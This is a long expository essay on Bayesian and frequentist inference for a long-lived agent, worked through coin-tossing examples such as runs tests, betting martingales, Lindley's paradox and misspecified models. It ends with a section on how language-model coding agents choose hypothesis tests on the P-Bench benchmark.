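weight = 1 − (upper limit − lower limit).

Before any tosses, the interval is [0, 1] and the weight is 0. After ten million tosses, half of them heads, a 95% interval gives a weight of 0.9994. A Bayesian can reply that the agent would already respond differently to new data in these two states. If it started with a uniform prior, ten heads in a row would raise its probability of heads to 92% if they were its first tosses, but leave it at 50% if they came after the ten million.

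The weight can fall as the agent learns more. In one of Peden's examples, 10 of the 100 tickets in an urn are blue, so the probability of drawing a blue ticket is exactly 10%. The agent then learns that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is somewhere between 20% and 100%. The weight drops from 1 to 0.2. It similarly drops when an agent with good records of coin tosses learns that someone will spin the coin instead.

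### The alternating coin

Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 100 tosses, and the agent considers only two hypotheses, a 0.5 chance of heads and a 0.7 chance. Each head multiplies the odds for fairness by 0.5/0.7 and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.3. After 50 of each, the Bayes factor for fairness is

(0.25 / 0.21)⁵⁰, or about 6,100 to 1.

A test on the number of heads gives a p-value of 1, since 50 heads is the average for a fair coin. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of heads is 0.40 to 0.60. An agent with a uniform prior assigns a 50% probability to heads on the next toss. None of these calculations shows a problem, yet anyone who reads the record can predict every toss.

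All of them treat the tosses as exchangeable, so they use the number of heads and ignore the order. A runs test uses the order by counting runs, which are unbroken series of the same result, so HHT has two. If 50 heads and 50 tails fall in random order, the expected number of runs is 51, with a standard deviation of about 5. The alternating coin has 100 runs, almost ten standard deviations above the expected number. Only 2 of the roughly 10²⁹ possible orders have that many.

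### Betting against exchangeability

An ordinary runs test needs a planned number of tosses. An agent that wants to keep watching a process can use a conformal test martingale, which is a betting game against exchangeability. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, describes the method:

1. Give each result a score for how strange it looks among the results so far. For a coin, the score can simply be 1 for heads and 0 for tails.
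2. Turn the newest score into a p-value. Count the results with a higher score, add a random fraction of those with the same score (including the newest), and divide by the number of results so far.
3. Before each new p-value, bet on where between 0 and 1 it will fall, using only the earlier p-values. If the results are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly, so set odds that would be fair in that case.
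4. Multiply the money by the outcome of each bet, and raise an alarm if $1 ever becomes $20.

By Ville's theorem, exchangeable data lead to an alarm at most 5% of the time, however long the agent watches.

When k of the first n tosses are heads, the p-value of the nth toss falls between 0 and k/n if it is a head and between k/n and 1 if it is a tail. The alternating coin's p-values therefore mostly switch between the lower and upper halves of the range. In *Conformal testing*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021) tried a simple bet for sequences that tend to repeat. The reverse of that bet suits this coin. The agent multiplies its money by 1.8 if the p-value changes halves and by 0.2 if it doesn't, so six wins in a row turn $1 into $34. The random fraction sometimes puts a head in the wrong half, which loses two bets, but on average the agent wins 95 of its 99 bets. It typically ends with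 around 10²¹ dollars.

The agent could never make a profit by betting on the tosses themselves. Suppose a bet multiplies the agent's money by a after heads and by b after tails. Exchangeable sequences include tosses of coins that almost always land heads, so a can't exceed 1 without giving the agent an unfair advantage. They also include tosses of coins that almost always land tails, so b can't exceed 1 either. Betting on p-values avoids this problem because the gambler no longer knows exactly how each toss landed.

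Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, found another solution. They calculate the average probability of the whole record under models in which the chance of heads depends on the previous toss, then divide it by the record's highest probability under any fixed chance of heads. This ratio is an e-value that keeps its guarantee under optional stopping. For the alternating coin, it passes 20 at the tenth toss and reaches about 4 × 10²⁷ by the hundredth.

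No method can detect every departure from exchangeability. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a sequence whose first toss has one chance of heads and all later tosses another. The agent sees the first toss only once, so it can't reliably detect the difference. It has to choose which patterns to look for, but it can split its starting dollar among bets on several, such as alternation, streaks and gradual drift. If it splits the dollar equally among four bets, it ends up with at least a quarter of what it would have had by putting the whole dollar on the best one.

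These methods are already used in practice. Vovk applied one to staff absences at a Brazilian courier company and found decisive evidence that the pattern wasn't stable. *WATCH* (2025) uses them to monitor AI systems after deployment, and *Betting on Moments* (2026) comes with open-source code. An alarm indicates that the order matters, but the agent still has to work out why.

### Bayes within a model, tests to criticise it

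The statistician George Box thought that an agent in this position needs both schools. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, distinguishes estimation, which works out what the data imply if a model is right, from criticism, which asks whether the data fit the model at all. He assigned estimation to Bayes' rule and criticism to significance tests. For a model A with an unknown quantity θ and data y, the division follows from

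P(θ, y | A) = P(θ | y, A) × P(y | A).

The posterior, P(θ | y, A), is calculated assuming the model is correct, so it can't show that the model is wrong. But a low value of P(y | A), the probability the model gave to these data in advance, suggests that the model may be wrong if other possible data had much higher values.

Box's example uses a prior with a mean of 0.2 and the weight of 20 trials, followed by ten new trials. If these are coin tosses, the model gives exactly three heads a probability of 17%, so that result is no cause for concern, but it gives eight or more heads a probability of only 0.13%. If eight heads come up, the posterior mean is 0.40, which looks like an ordinary estimate. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, therefore advise using the posterior only after such checks have failed to discredit the model.

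Box's general check calculates how often the model would produce data less probable than those observed. Leonard (2021), in *5 enigmatic eighties*, objects that the result depends heavily on the prior and, for some models, uses only a few summary statistics of the data. The second problem arises with the alternating coin, because a model with one unknown chance of heads gives the same probability to every order of 50 heads and 50 tails. The general check therefore can't distinguish perfect alternation from any other order. Box also allowed checks on particular features of the data, and a check on the number of runs would detect the alternation.

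Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, prefer to check a model after fitting it. The agent draws a value of θ from its posterior, simulates a new data set of the same size, and repeats this many times. It then compares the simulations with the real data. For the alternating coin and a uniform prior, a simulated set of 100 tosses changes sides about 49 times, give or take 5, while the real coin changed sides 99 times.

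Comparing the number of heads would reveal nothing, because fitting the model already made the simulated number match the data. Some Bayesians complain that such checks use the data twice and so have little power to detect errors. Gelman answers in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) that low power means the model fits that aspect of the data almost automatically. This is a good answer if the agent also checks aspects that the model wasn't fitted to, as Laskey recommended for her own statistic.

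Gelman and Shalizi, like Box, treat the prior as a testable part of the model. They don't think it has to represent anyone's beliefs, and they rarely want the probability that a model is true, since they expect all their models to be false. When they studied American voters, they saw from plots that a model with the same income effect in every state didn't fit. They let the effect vary and learned, without ever calculating the probability of either model, that rich and poor people's votes differ much more in poor states than in rich ones.

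Frequentist methods need the same kind of criticism. Betancourt (2018), in *Calibrating Model-Based Inferences and Decisions*, notes that calculated error rates describe actual performance only if the model includes the true process or one close to it. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time in the long run but repeats its last result 60% of the time. In a long series of tosses, a nominal 5% test on the number of heads will reject fairness about 11% of the time.

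### Results that someone selected

A well-informed opponent can make even a fair coin unsafe to bet on. *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle* (Lingamneni, 2014) discusses a game in which someone writes a true statement on the heads side of a fair coin and its negation on the tails side. The agent sees which statement lands face up but doesn't know whether it is true. Heads comes up half the time, so 50 cents seems a fair price for a bet that pays $1 on heads. But if the statements are about French history and an opponent can judge 70% of them correctly, the opponent makes a steady profit by choosing when to buy and when to sell the bet at 50 cents.

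The agent doesn't need to know what the opponent knows if it can find out how often the opponent may withhold a bet. Suppose the opponent always sells bets on heads and withholds a share w of them. In the worst case, all the withheld bets would have won, so the long-run share of heads among the remaining bets is

(0.5 − w) / (1 − w).

Suppose half of all bets pay a dollar, the rest pay nothing, and an opponent can withhold up to a fraction w of the bets. If w is 1%, at least about 49.5% of the remaining bets will win in the long run, so the agent can safely buy them at a third of a dollar each. At that price, it can expect a long-run profit whenever w is below a quarter. If w is a half, the opponent could withhold every winning bet, and all the remaining bets would lose.

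The same applies to data. The Belgian coin's p-value of 0.066 is valid only if nobody chose this coin because of its result. If a newspaper had spin counts for 20 fair coins and printed only the most lopsided, the printed result would be at least that extreme about 75% of the time. Bayesians must allow for selection too, by asking how probable it was that *these data would reach the agent*. If a seller keeps tossing until there are ten heads to show and hides the tails, the ten heads are no evidence about the coin's bias. An agent that can't find out how someone chose the data should toss the coin itself.

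### How firm the distinctions are

Several recent works object that whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that people normally call a coin toss aleatory, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes more generally that a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, adds that writers don't use the terms consistently.

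The objection is correct, and the coin-tossing study shows how much a result can depend on the model. The Bayes factor for a same-side bias was about 10¹⁷ to 1 when Bartoš and colleagues treated all the tossers as alike, but about 2,400 to 1 when they averaged over models that included differences between tossers. An agent can still use the distinctions, but it should call uncertainty "aleatory" only to mean that more tosses won't reduce it *under the present model*, and it should be ready to revise that judgment if a check fails.

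Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that doubt about the model itself is a third kind of uncertainty, which no calculation within the model can reveal. A model's error bars don't widen to account for what it leaves out. Fauriat retells the story of a turkey that is fed every morning and is most confident of its next meal just before the holiday. The turkey has no data that could reveal its mistake, whereas the 100 tosses of the alternating coin contain information that the model ignores. The confidence interval doesn't reflect that information, but a runs test can find it.

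Diagnostic checks can also give false alarms. If an agent applies four independent checks at the 5% level to every coin, about 19% of ordinary coins will fail at least one. Looking for more flexible patterns can make this worse. *Should you believe that this coin is fair?*, by the physicist William Bialek, found that agents that allow for a coin's bias to drift over time often mistake random sequences for biased ones. The probability of this error shrinks only as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of tosses, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. A lifelong agent should therefore treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, and include its checks in its error budget.

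Strict Bayesians think the agent should follow the same rule in every situation, which is to include every possibility in one prior and update as usual. This works well for the alternating coin. Suppose the agent gives a 99% probability to a fair coin and 1% to a process that changes sides with some unknown, constant chance. With a uniform prior over that chance, n alternating tosses favour the second hypothesis by 2ⁿ⁻¹/n to 1. After 12 tosses, the agent considers the second hypothesis more likely. If it had initially given that hypothesis a probability of one in a million, it would have needed 26 tosses.

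The agent must think of the process beforehand. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" solves this problem, because the agent would have to say how probable that hypothesis makes the data. A strict Bayesian can reply that someone also has to think of the runs test, and Ramdas and colleagues' result supports this reply, since no test detects everything. Still, a test requires less foresight than a prior. To count runs, the agent only needs to suspect that the order of the data might matter, but to do a Bayesian update, it needs a probability for every sequence under each alternative.

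## What goes wrong when one method is used for everything

An agent that uses only hypothesis tests will accumulate false alarms over a long stream of true null hypotheses, and optional stopping can add more. It will also have trouble with very large samples and with questions about a single case. An agent that uses only Bayesian updating has other problems, most of which come from its prior or its model.

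### Lindley's paradox

Suppose a coin lands heads 501,000 times in a million tosses. A fair coin gives 500,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 500, so this result is two standard deviations above average. The two-sided p-value is about 0.046, and an agent that tests at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

A fair coin gives exactly 501,000 heads in 1,000,000 flips with probability 0.000108. Under a uniform alternative, the probability is 1/1,000,001, or about 0.000001. The Bayes factor is therefore about 108 to 1 in favor of fairness. An agent that started from even odds is now 99% sure that the coin is fair.

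The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley described this conflict in 1957, and Harold Jeffreys had mentioned it in 1939. If the number of heads is z standard deviations from the average, the Bayes factor for fairness against a uniform alternative is roughly

0.8 × √n × e^(−z²/2),

where n is the number of tosses. The p-value depends only on z. With z fixed at 2, the p-value stays near 0.05 while the Bayes factor grows with the square root of n:

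| Tosses | Heads | Bayes factor, uniform alternative | Bayes factor, alternative from 0.49 to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1.1 to 1 for fairness | About even |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 11 to 1 for fairness | 2.3 to 1 for bias |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 108 to 1 for fairness | 2.2 to 1 for fairness |
| 100,000,000 | 50,010,000 | 1,080 to 1 for fairness | 22 to 1 for fairness |

The uniform alternative fits the data poorly after a million tosses because only about 0.2% of the chances it allows are within two standard errors of 0.501. An alternative confined to chances between 0.49 and 0.51 is more realistic for a coin. It reduces the odds in favor of a fair coin from 108 to 1 to about 2 to 1, leaving the agent only 68% sure that the coin is fair. This only postpones the conflict, because by a hundred million tosses the evidence strongly favors a fair coin over the narrow alternative too.

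*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) makes a frequentist argument that the two conclusions don't conflict, because a test allows for some type I errors. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) says that pointing out that the two methods calculate different quantities is a "trivial" resolution, and that the deep issue is how the Bayes factor changes with the sample size. An agent that has to decide what to do with the coin faces the same issue.

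Jeffreys thought it a mistake to reject a null hypothesis at a constant multiple of the standard error, as Wagenmakers and Ly (2022) explain in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*. Lindley similarly remarked that a 5% significance level means different things in small and large samples (quoted in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, 2013). A frequentist can accept this advice. After a million tosses, the Bayes factor between a fair coin and the uniform alternative is 1 when the number of heads is 3.66 standard deviations from half a million. A test with that threshold has a type I error rate of 0.03% instead of 5%, and it still detects a 0.503 chance of heads 99% of the time. The mistake is using 5% at every sample size, which Neyman never recommended.

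Bayesians can also be careless, by using a uniform prior under the alternative hypothesis for every problem. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) connects the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox with priors of ever larger variance, under which the test always favors the null hypothesis. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors for which the Bayes factor no longer depends on the sample size.

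The special weight on fairness matters here too, as it did for the Belgian coin. An agent that uses a uniform prior instead gets a 95% credible interval of 0.50002 to 0.50198, practically the same as the confidence interval. The conflict returns if the agent gives half of its prior probability to a narrow range around one half. For the range from 0.4999 to 0.5001, the Bayes factor is still about 110 to 1. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) describes this effect for narrow intervals, and Wagenmakers and Ly also show that the paradox doesn't need prior probability on a single point.

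The dispute hardly matters for most purposes, since both agents should think the chance of heads is within about 0.2 percentage points of one half. It matters if an agent stores only "biased" or "fair" in its memory, without the size of the bias.

### Single cases

An agent that only tests also ignores what it already knows. Suppose it knows from physics and long records that tossed coins are rarely more than a percentage point from fair. It tosses a coin 100 times, and the coin's true chance of heads is 0.51. A 5% test rejects fairness if there are at least 61 heads or at most 39, which happens in about 4% of such runs. In those runs the observed share of heads is at least 11 points from one half, so it exaggerates the true bias at least elevenfold. In more than a quarter of them, the coin appears to favor tails.

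After seeing 61 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian whose prior had a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point would estimate the chance of heads at 50.1%. One with a uniform prior would estimate 60.8% and be as wrong as the hypothesis tester. Bayes' rule helps here only because it lets the agent use what it already knows.

A careful frequentist would use the same knowledge before tossing. Detecting a 0.51 chance of heads with 80% power takes almost 20,000 tosses, so a test with 100 is hardly worth running. Dethier pointed out that frequentists also allow Bayes' rule if the knowledge is a known frequency in a population from which someone drew the coin at random. But once the 61 heads are in, frequentist tests in general can't take account of other kinds of knowledge, such as a physical argument that extra weight barely affects a tossed coin.

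Treating a failure to reject as proof of fairness is misuse, but a lifelong agent can easily make this mistake. Suppose a coin has a 0.56 chance of heads, and the agent tosses it 50 times a day for five days, recording "fair" whenever a 5% test doesn't reject fairness. Each test has a power of only about 10%, so there is a 59% chance that all five verdicts will be "fair". By Ritmeester's method of turning verdicts into Bayes factors, five failures to reject favour fairness over a 0.56 chance of heads by only 1.4 to 1.

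Mayo would have the agent record which biases the tests could have detected, and a confidence interval would give much the same information. A Bayesian avoids the mistake more naturally, because a Bayes factor near 1 is visibly weak evidence. But as in the million-toss example, a Bayesian with a very wide alternative hypothesis can overstate the evidence for fairness.

Other questions have no obvious long run. Sprenger (2013), in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*, describes the dispute that followed when the European physics laboratory CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. If the particle didn't exist, chance would produce results as extreme as CERN's only about one time in two million. The Bayesian statistician Tony O'Hagan objected that demanding such strong evidence makes sense only if the particle was extremely improbable beforehand or a false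 announcement would be disastrous. Neyman could have replied that the long run consists of all the discoveries physicists announce.

His reply doesn't help when there are no data. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 if a coin that has since been melted down was biased. The agent can't test the coin, and it can't work out what to pay from a type I error rate. According to Sprenger, Fisher thought that scientists rarely have reliable information on which to base a prior that isn't arbitrary, so a frequentist may think the honest answer is to name no price. A Bayesian can always name a price, but without records of similar coins it may be a poor one. If there are such records, Kyburg's agent can use them too.

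### Priors that exclude the truth

The simplest way for an updating agent to fail is to be certain of something false. In *Objectivity and Bias*, the philosopher Gordon Belot considers an agent that is certain a coin is fair. The agent gives every other hypothesis a prior of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise, so it would stay certain after a billion heads in a row. An agent that gave a one-in-a-million chance to the coin having an unknown bias, with all values equally likely, would think the coin was probably biased after 25 heads in a row.

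The standard Bayesian safeguard, which Lindley called Cromwell's rule, is to give no possibility a probability of exactly zero unless it is logically impossible. This is easy to do for one coin, so failing to do it is careless, but it is harder when the agent doesn't realise that its list of hypotheses is incomplete.

Suppose an agent thinks that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.7, each equally likely, and the true chance is 0.6. After 1,000 tosses it will probably have seen about 600 heads. If it saw 590, it gives odds of about 55,000 to 1 that the chance is 0.5. If it saw 610, it is 99.8% sure that the chance is 0.7. Overall, it has nearly a three-in-four chance of being more than 99% sure of one of the two false hypotheses. More tosses mostly make it more confident, because Bayes' rule compares the two hypotheses with each other and doesn't test whether either fits the data.

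A frequentist would have noticed that neither hypothesis fits, because both 590 and 610 heads are more than five standard deviations from what either hypothesis predicts. An agent that tested only the hypothesis it favoured less could miss that the other also fits badly, but one further test would show this. A Bayesian can find the same problem by checking the model, as Box advised, but that requires more than updating.

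### When the model is slightly wrong

An agent can go astray even if its list includes a hypothesis that would serve it very well. Peter Grünwald, one of the statisticians behind e-values, and Thijs van Ommen showed this with linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data as follows:

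1. Toss a fair coin for each data point.
2. On one face, make the point "easy" by setting all the variables and the outcome to zero.
3. On the other, draw 50 variables at random, add up the first four, multiply by 0.1 and add noise to get the outcome.

The Bayesian averaged 51 models, each using the first k variables, with k running from 0 to 50. All of them wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large at every point, when the easy points had none. The model with four variables was still the best of the 51. With the right weights, it predicted the outcome as well as possible and could also give the correct average error.

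When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the easy points and adjusted the noise to match, the posterior soon settled on that model. When they included the easy points, it moved to larger and larger models as data came in, and the Bayesian made poor predictions with too much confidence. Averaged over 30 runs, the method did recover at very large sample sizes, but recovery took much longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, though they stress that their experiments don't prove this.

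This happens because Bayes' rule raises the posterior probability of hypotheses that give the data a high probability, but the agent predicts with a mixture of all its hypotheses. A mixture of many complicated models can be precise at the easy points, where the models all agree, and vague elsewhere, which no single model on the list can do. The mixture therefore predicts the probabilities of outcomes better than the best single model, even though most of the models in it are bad. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression".

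The agent could also look for evidence of this failure. In one run, after about 90 points, the mixture had beaten the best single model by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰ (less than one in ten trillion) under the agent's own prior, so the model or the prior was clearly wrong.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, slows down learning:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

The exponent η is called the learning rate. Ordinary updating has η = 1, and at η = 0 the agent ignores the data. With η = 0.5, 100 coin tosses count as 50. To choose η, SafeBayes goes through the data in order with each of a range of values. For each new point, it calculates the expected loss from predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior based on the earlier points. It then picks the η with the lowest total loss. This rule penalizes a posterior spread over bad hypotheses, even if their mixture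 predicts well. In the experiments, SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong. When the model was right, it did only slightly worse in the main experiment.

Changing the prior rarely helped. A statistician who plotted the data would see that half of the points were identical and could choose a better model, but an agent that works without supervision may not plot anything. Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen", but they cite similar results with real data on temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution in London.

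Switching to frequentist methods would not have been enough either. Least squares overfitted even more in a related example, and AIC and cross-validation, two common tools for choosing a model without a prior, also had severe problems. Cross-validation did work when the researchers used it to choose η and scored it by squared error, the kind of accuracy they wanted. In the *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems with wrong models.

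### When a simple average beats a natural prior

Bayesian updating can also fail when the model is right but has a huge number of unknowns. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2014) gives examples in which Bayesian estimates based on natural priors are worse than those from simple frequentist estimators. The first example is a survey in which some people are more likely than others to have their answers recorded.

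Suppose a warehouse holds a million bent coins, and the agent wants their average chance of heads. A machine picks 10,000 coins at random, tosses each once, and reports each result with the probability printed on that coin's label. Half of the coins are labeled 0.9 and have a 0.9 chance of heads. The others are labeled 0.1 and have a 0.3 chance of heads. The true average is 0.6, but the agent knows only the labels and the reported results. It should see about 4,050 heads in 4,500 reports from the first kind of coin and 150 heads in 500 reports from the second.

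The frequentist Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each reported head by its probability of being reported, adds these up and divides by the number of coins picked:

(4,050 / 0.9 + 150 / 0.1) / 10,000 = 0.60.

It needs no assumption about how the coins differ. A Bayesian who gives every coin its own independent uniform prior learns almost nothing about the 995,000 coins with no reported result, and estimates 0.50. A Bayesian who assumes that the coins' chances of heads follow the same distribution whatever their labels estimates 4,200/5,000, or 0.84. The reporting probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule, so the labels don't affect either estimate. The labels would matter only if the prior connected them with the coins' chances of heads.

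Most Bayesians would think of making that connection when there are only two kinds of label. It is harder to think of when every coin has a different label and nothing suggests a pattern. Ritov and colleagues imagine a university that uses everything it knows about its students to choose some for a survey, while the statistician wants to know only how many are firstborn. Learning how the university chose them gives the statistician no obvious reason to change any beliefs about who is firstborn.

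*The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, an essay by a statistician who had hoped to defend a universal prior, gives a similar example. If 80 of 100 sampled patients survive, the survival rate is probably near 80%, but a natural prior over how survival might depend on thousands of measurements can leave the estimate near 50%. The statistician found a prior that fixed this, then realised that the next question, such as the survival rate in a complicated subgroup, might need another. Ritov and colleagues similarly report that one prior built to reproduce the Horvitz–Thompson estimate gives estimates of other quantities that don't approach the truth, no matter how much data is collected.

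In another example, Ritov and colleagues added noise to a greyscale image of 367 by 300 pixels, then estimated the original by pulling each noisy pixel towards the average. This made the individual pixels more accurate. They report a 65% reduction in mean squared error, though the variances they give imply about 35%. They then used a second, unrelated image as weights and estimated the weighted sum of the pixels in the first. Over 1,000 simulations, the typical error was 19.01 with the adjusted pixels and 1.04 with the raw, noisy ones. The small errors introduced by the adjustment didn't cancel in the sum because the two images happened to be correlated.

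Ritov and colleagues prove that if some estimator works uniformly well, the Bayesian posterior does equally well for a set of true values to which the prior gives probability 1. They don't find this very reassuring, because in high dimensions a convenient prior can give almost no probability to ordinary possibilities. In their example, a list of unknown quantities has a bell-shaped prior. The prior probability that the list has somewhat fewer extreme values than a bell curve would is 82% for 5 quantities, 27% for 50 and 0.25% for 500.

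This failure affects strict Bayesians, who choose a prior from their beliefs and must then use it for every question. A pragmatic Bayesian can build a prior for each question, and Ritov and colleagues say they are not arguing against Bayesian methods as such. The frequentist estimator can also give impossible values. If the machine picks only 100 coins, and one with a reporting probability of 0.001 comes up heads and is reported, that coin alone adds 10 to an estimate that should never exceed 1.

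### Certainty of one's own success

Belot objects to the reassurance that such theorems offer. Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of heads and tails and must say, after each result, whether the share of heads will converge to one half. Every finite record is compatible with both answers, so an opponent who knows the agent's method can defeat it. The opponent shows only heads until the agent answers "no", then alternates heads and tails until the agent answers "yes", and so on. The agent either keeps changing its answer forever or settles on a wrong one.

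No method can avoid this. Belot also proves that an agent that never closes its mind on the question will keep changing its answer forever on sequences that are "typical" in a topological sense. A modest agent would conclude that it might well fail, but a Bayesian agent must give probability 1 to its eventual success, whatever its prior. Belot finds it hard to believe that rationality requires such confidence.

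The weak point in Belot's argument is its topological sense of "typical". A fair coin's share of heads converges to one half with probability 1, yet the sequences that converge this way are atypical in the topological sense. A Bayesian can reasonably decline to base any confidence on that sense, and Belot grants that its relevance needs further argument. Others have changed the rules of probability so that they can describe agents who aren't certain of succeeding. Brian Weatherson uses a set of priors, and Adam Elga drops the requirement that probabilities add up over infinitely many possibilities.

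Unlike the earlier failures, this one follows from the standard Bayesian axioms, so careful use can't prevent it. A frequentist can't solve the problem either, but doesn't have to be certain of solving it. No real agent sees an infinite sequence, so the practical lesson is modest. The agent can't use its prior to detect that the prior itself is bad, so it should also track how often the predictions it gives 90% probability come true.

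### The cost of computing

A prior that avoided all these problems would have to cover very many possibilities. An agent that assigned a separate probability to each possible sequence of 100 coin tosses would need about 10³⁰ probabilities. If it treats the tosses as exchangeable, it needs only 101, one for each possible number of heads. Similarly, Grünwald and van Ommen's Bayesian averaged only 51 models because the variables came in a fixed order. If any subset of the 50 variables might matter, there would be about 10¹⁵ models.

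The computation that Bayesian updating requires pushes the agent towards simple models, which are more likely to be wrong. An ideal Bayesian must also give every logical truth a probability of 1, which Belot notes is more than any ordinary computer can do. I. J. Good's type II rationality would let the agent settle for an approximation, but the agent might lose the guarantees of the full calculation.

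Tests often take less computation than Bayesian updating. A z-test on a million tosses needs one count and a square root. But frequentist methods for complicated models can also be slow, particularly if the agent has to simulate thousands of data sets to find their error rates.

### A coin that fools both

Suppose a coin-tossing machine repeats the last face 90% of the time and lands heads half the time in the long run. In 900 tosses it gives 495 heads, or 55%. An agent that assumes the tosses are independent calculates a standard error of √(0.25/900), about 0.017.

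The tosses are far from independent. The correlation between successive tosses is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and between tosses k places apart it is 0.8ᵏ. In a long series, this multiplies the variance of the share of heads by

1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 1 + 2 × 4 = 9.

The 900 tosses are therefore worth about 100 independent ones, and the true standard error is 0.05.

| | Counted as 900 independent tosses | Counted as 100 |
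|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 0.52 to 0.58 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 95% credible interval, uniform prior | 0.52 to 0.58 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Two-sided p-value, normal approximation | 0.003 | 0.32 |
| Bayes factor, uniform alternative | 3.8 to 1 for bias | 4.9 to 1 for fairness |

Both intervals are about three times too narrow. Over many such series, a nominal 95% interval of either kind contains the true value only about 49% of the time, and a 5% test rejects fairness about 51% of the time. More tosses don't fix this, because the intervals shrink but stay about three times too narrow.

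The mistake was to assume independence, as defenders of either method could rightly say. Switching between frequentist and Bayesian methods would not have prevented it, but looking at the order of the results would have. Like the alternating coin, this machine fails a runs test. Independent tosses of a fair coin would give about 451 runs in 900 tosses, and the machine gives about 91, which is 24 standard deviations too few.

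Once the agent knows this, it can fix its analysis with either method. A Bayesian can add the chance of repeating the last face to the model as another unknown. A learning rate of 1/9 would also make 900 tosses count as 100, but the agent would first have to know how sticky the coin is. A frequentist can cut the series into 30 blocks of 30 tosses and measure how much the share of heads varies between blocks. The resulting standard error is about 8% too small on average, because neighbouring blocks are still slightly correlated. Longer blocks reduce this shortfall.

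## How language-model agents choose and carry out inferences

Many researchers now delegate data analysis to agents in which a large language model writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, including 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. These agents often choose a method at run time, when they already have the data.

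### Picking a test

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks from economics, biology and medicine. The agent gets a research question, a data set and a description of the variables, and must choose a test, run it, report a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The answer key comes from published papers and course notes, and the researchers reran their analyses. The 222 hard tasks need a carefully specified model or contain planted faults such as outliers.

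The choice of test can change the conclusion. In one of Miao and colleagues' simulated training tasks, 200 web requests go to two groups of servers, and the agent must determine whether the response times have different distributions. A t-test, which compares averages, gives a p-value of 0.07, while a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, gives 0.018. The rank test is the better choice because a few very slow requests can hide a difference in averages.

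The researchers scored each attempt in two ways. The lenient score requires only the right verdict. The strict score also requires the p-value to be within 0.5 of the key's after both are converted to standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. If the key were the Belgian coin's 0.066, any p-value between 0.05 and about 0.18 would pass.

| Model | Easy, right verdict | Easy, strict | Hard, right verdict | Hard, strict |
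|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 65% | 58% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71% | 54% | 47% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 46% | 58% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 79% | 41% | 52% | 24% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87% | 64% | 66% | 33% |

Tossing a fair coin for each hard task would get half of the verdicts right, so 58% is a poor result. Attempts without a readable answer counted as wrong, which may be why DeepSeek scored below half. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

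Miao and colleagues built their own agent, Fisher-R1, from Qwen2.5-Coder. They first trained the model to imitate 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, with most of the reward for getting close to the right p-value. This raised the 14-billion-parameter model's strict score on the hard tasks from 24% to 33%. Training the same model on StatQA, a set of questions about which statistical method suits a problem, raised the score only to 27%.

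Much of the improvement came from fewer operational failures, which had little to do with choosing a test. In one run of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version through all 425 tasks, training cut operational failures from 185 to 36 and wrong choices of method from 50 to 29. Of the 213 tasks the trained version still failed, 78 involved a badly specified model or design, including the 29 wrong choices of method, and 65 involved mishandled data faults.

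The scores also measure agreement with a reference analysis, not whether the conclusion is true. In the simulated training tasks, the answer key is the standard method's result on each data set. When the simulation contains no effect, about one data set in twenty will still give a p-value below 5%, and the agent is then rewarded for rejecting a true null hypothesis. This is a sensible way to teach an agent to run a test properly, but it doesn't teach it how often such rejections are mistaken.

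### Noticing a problem without acting on it

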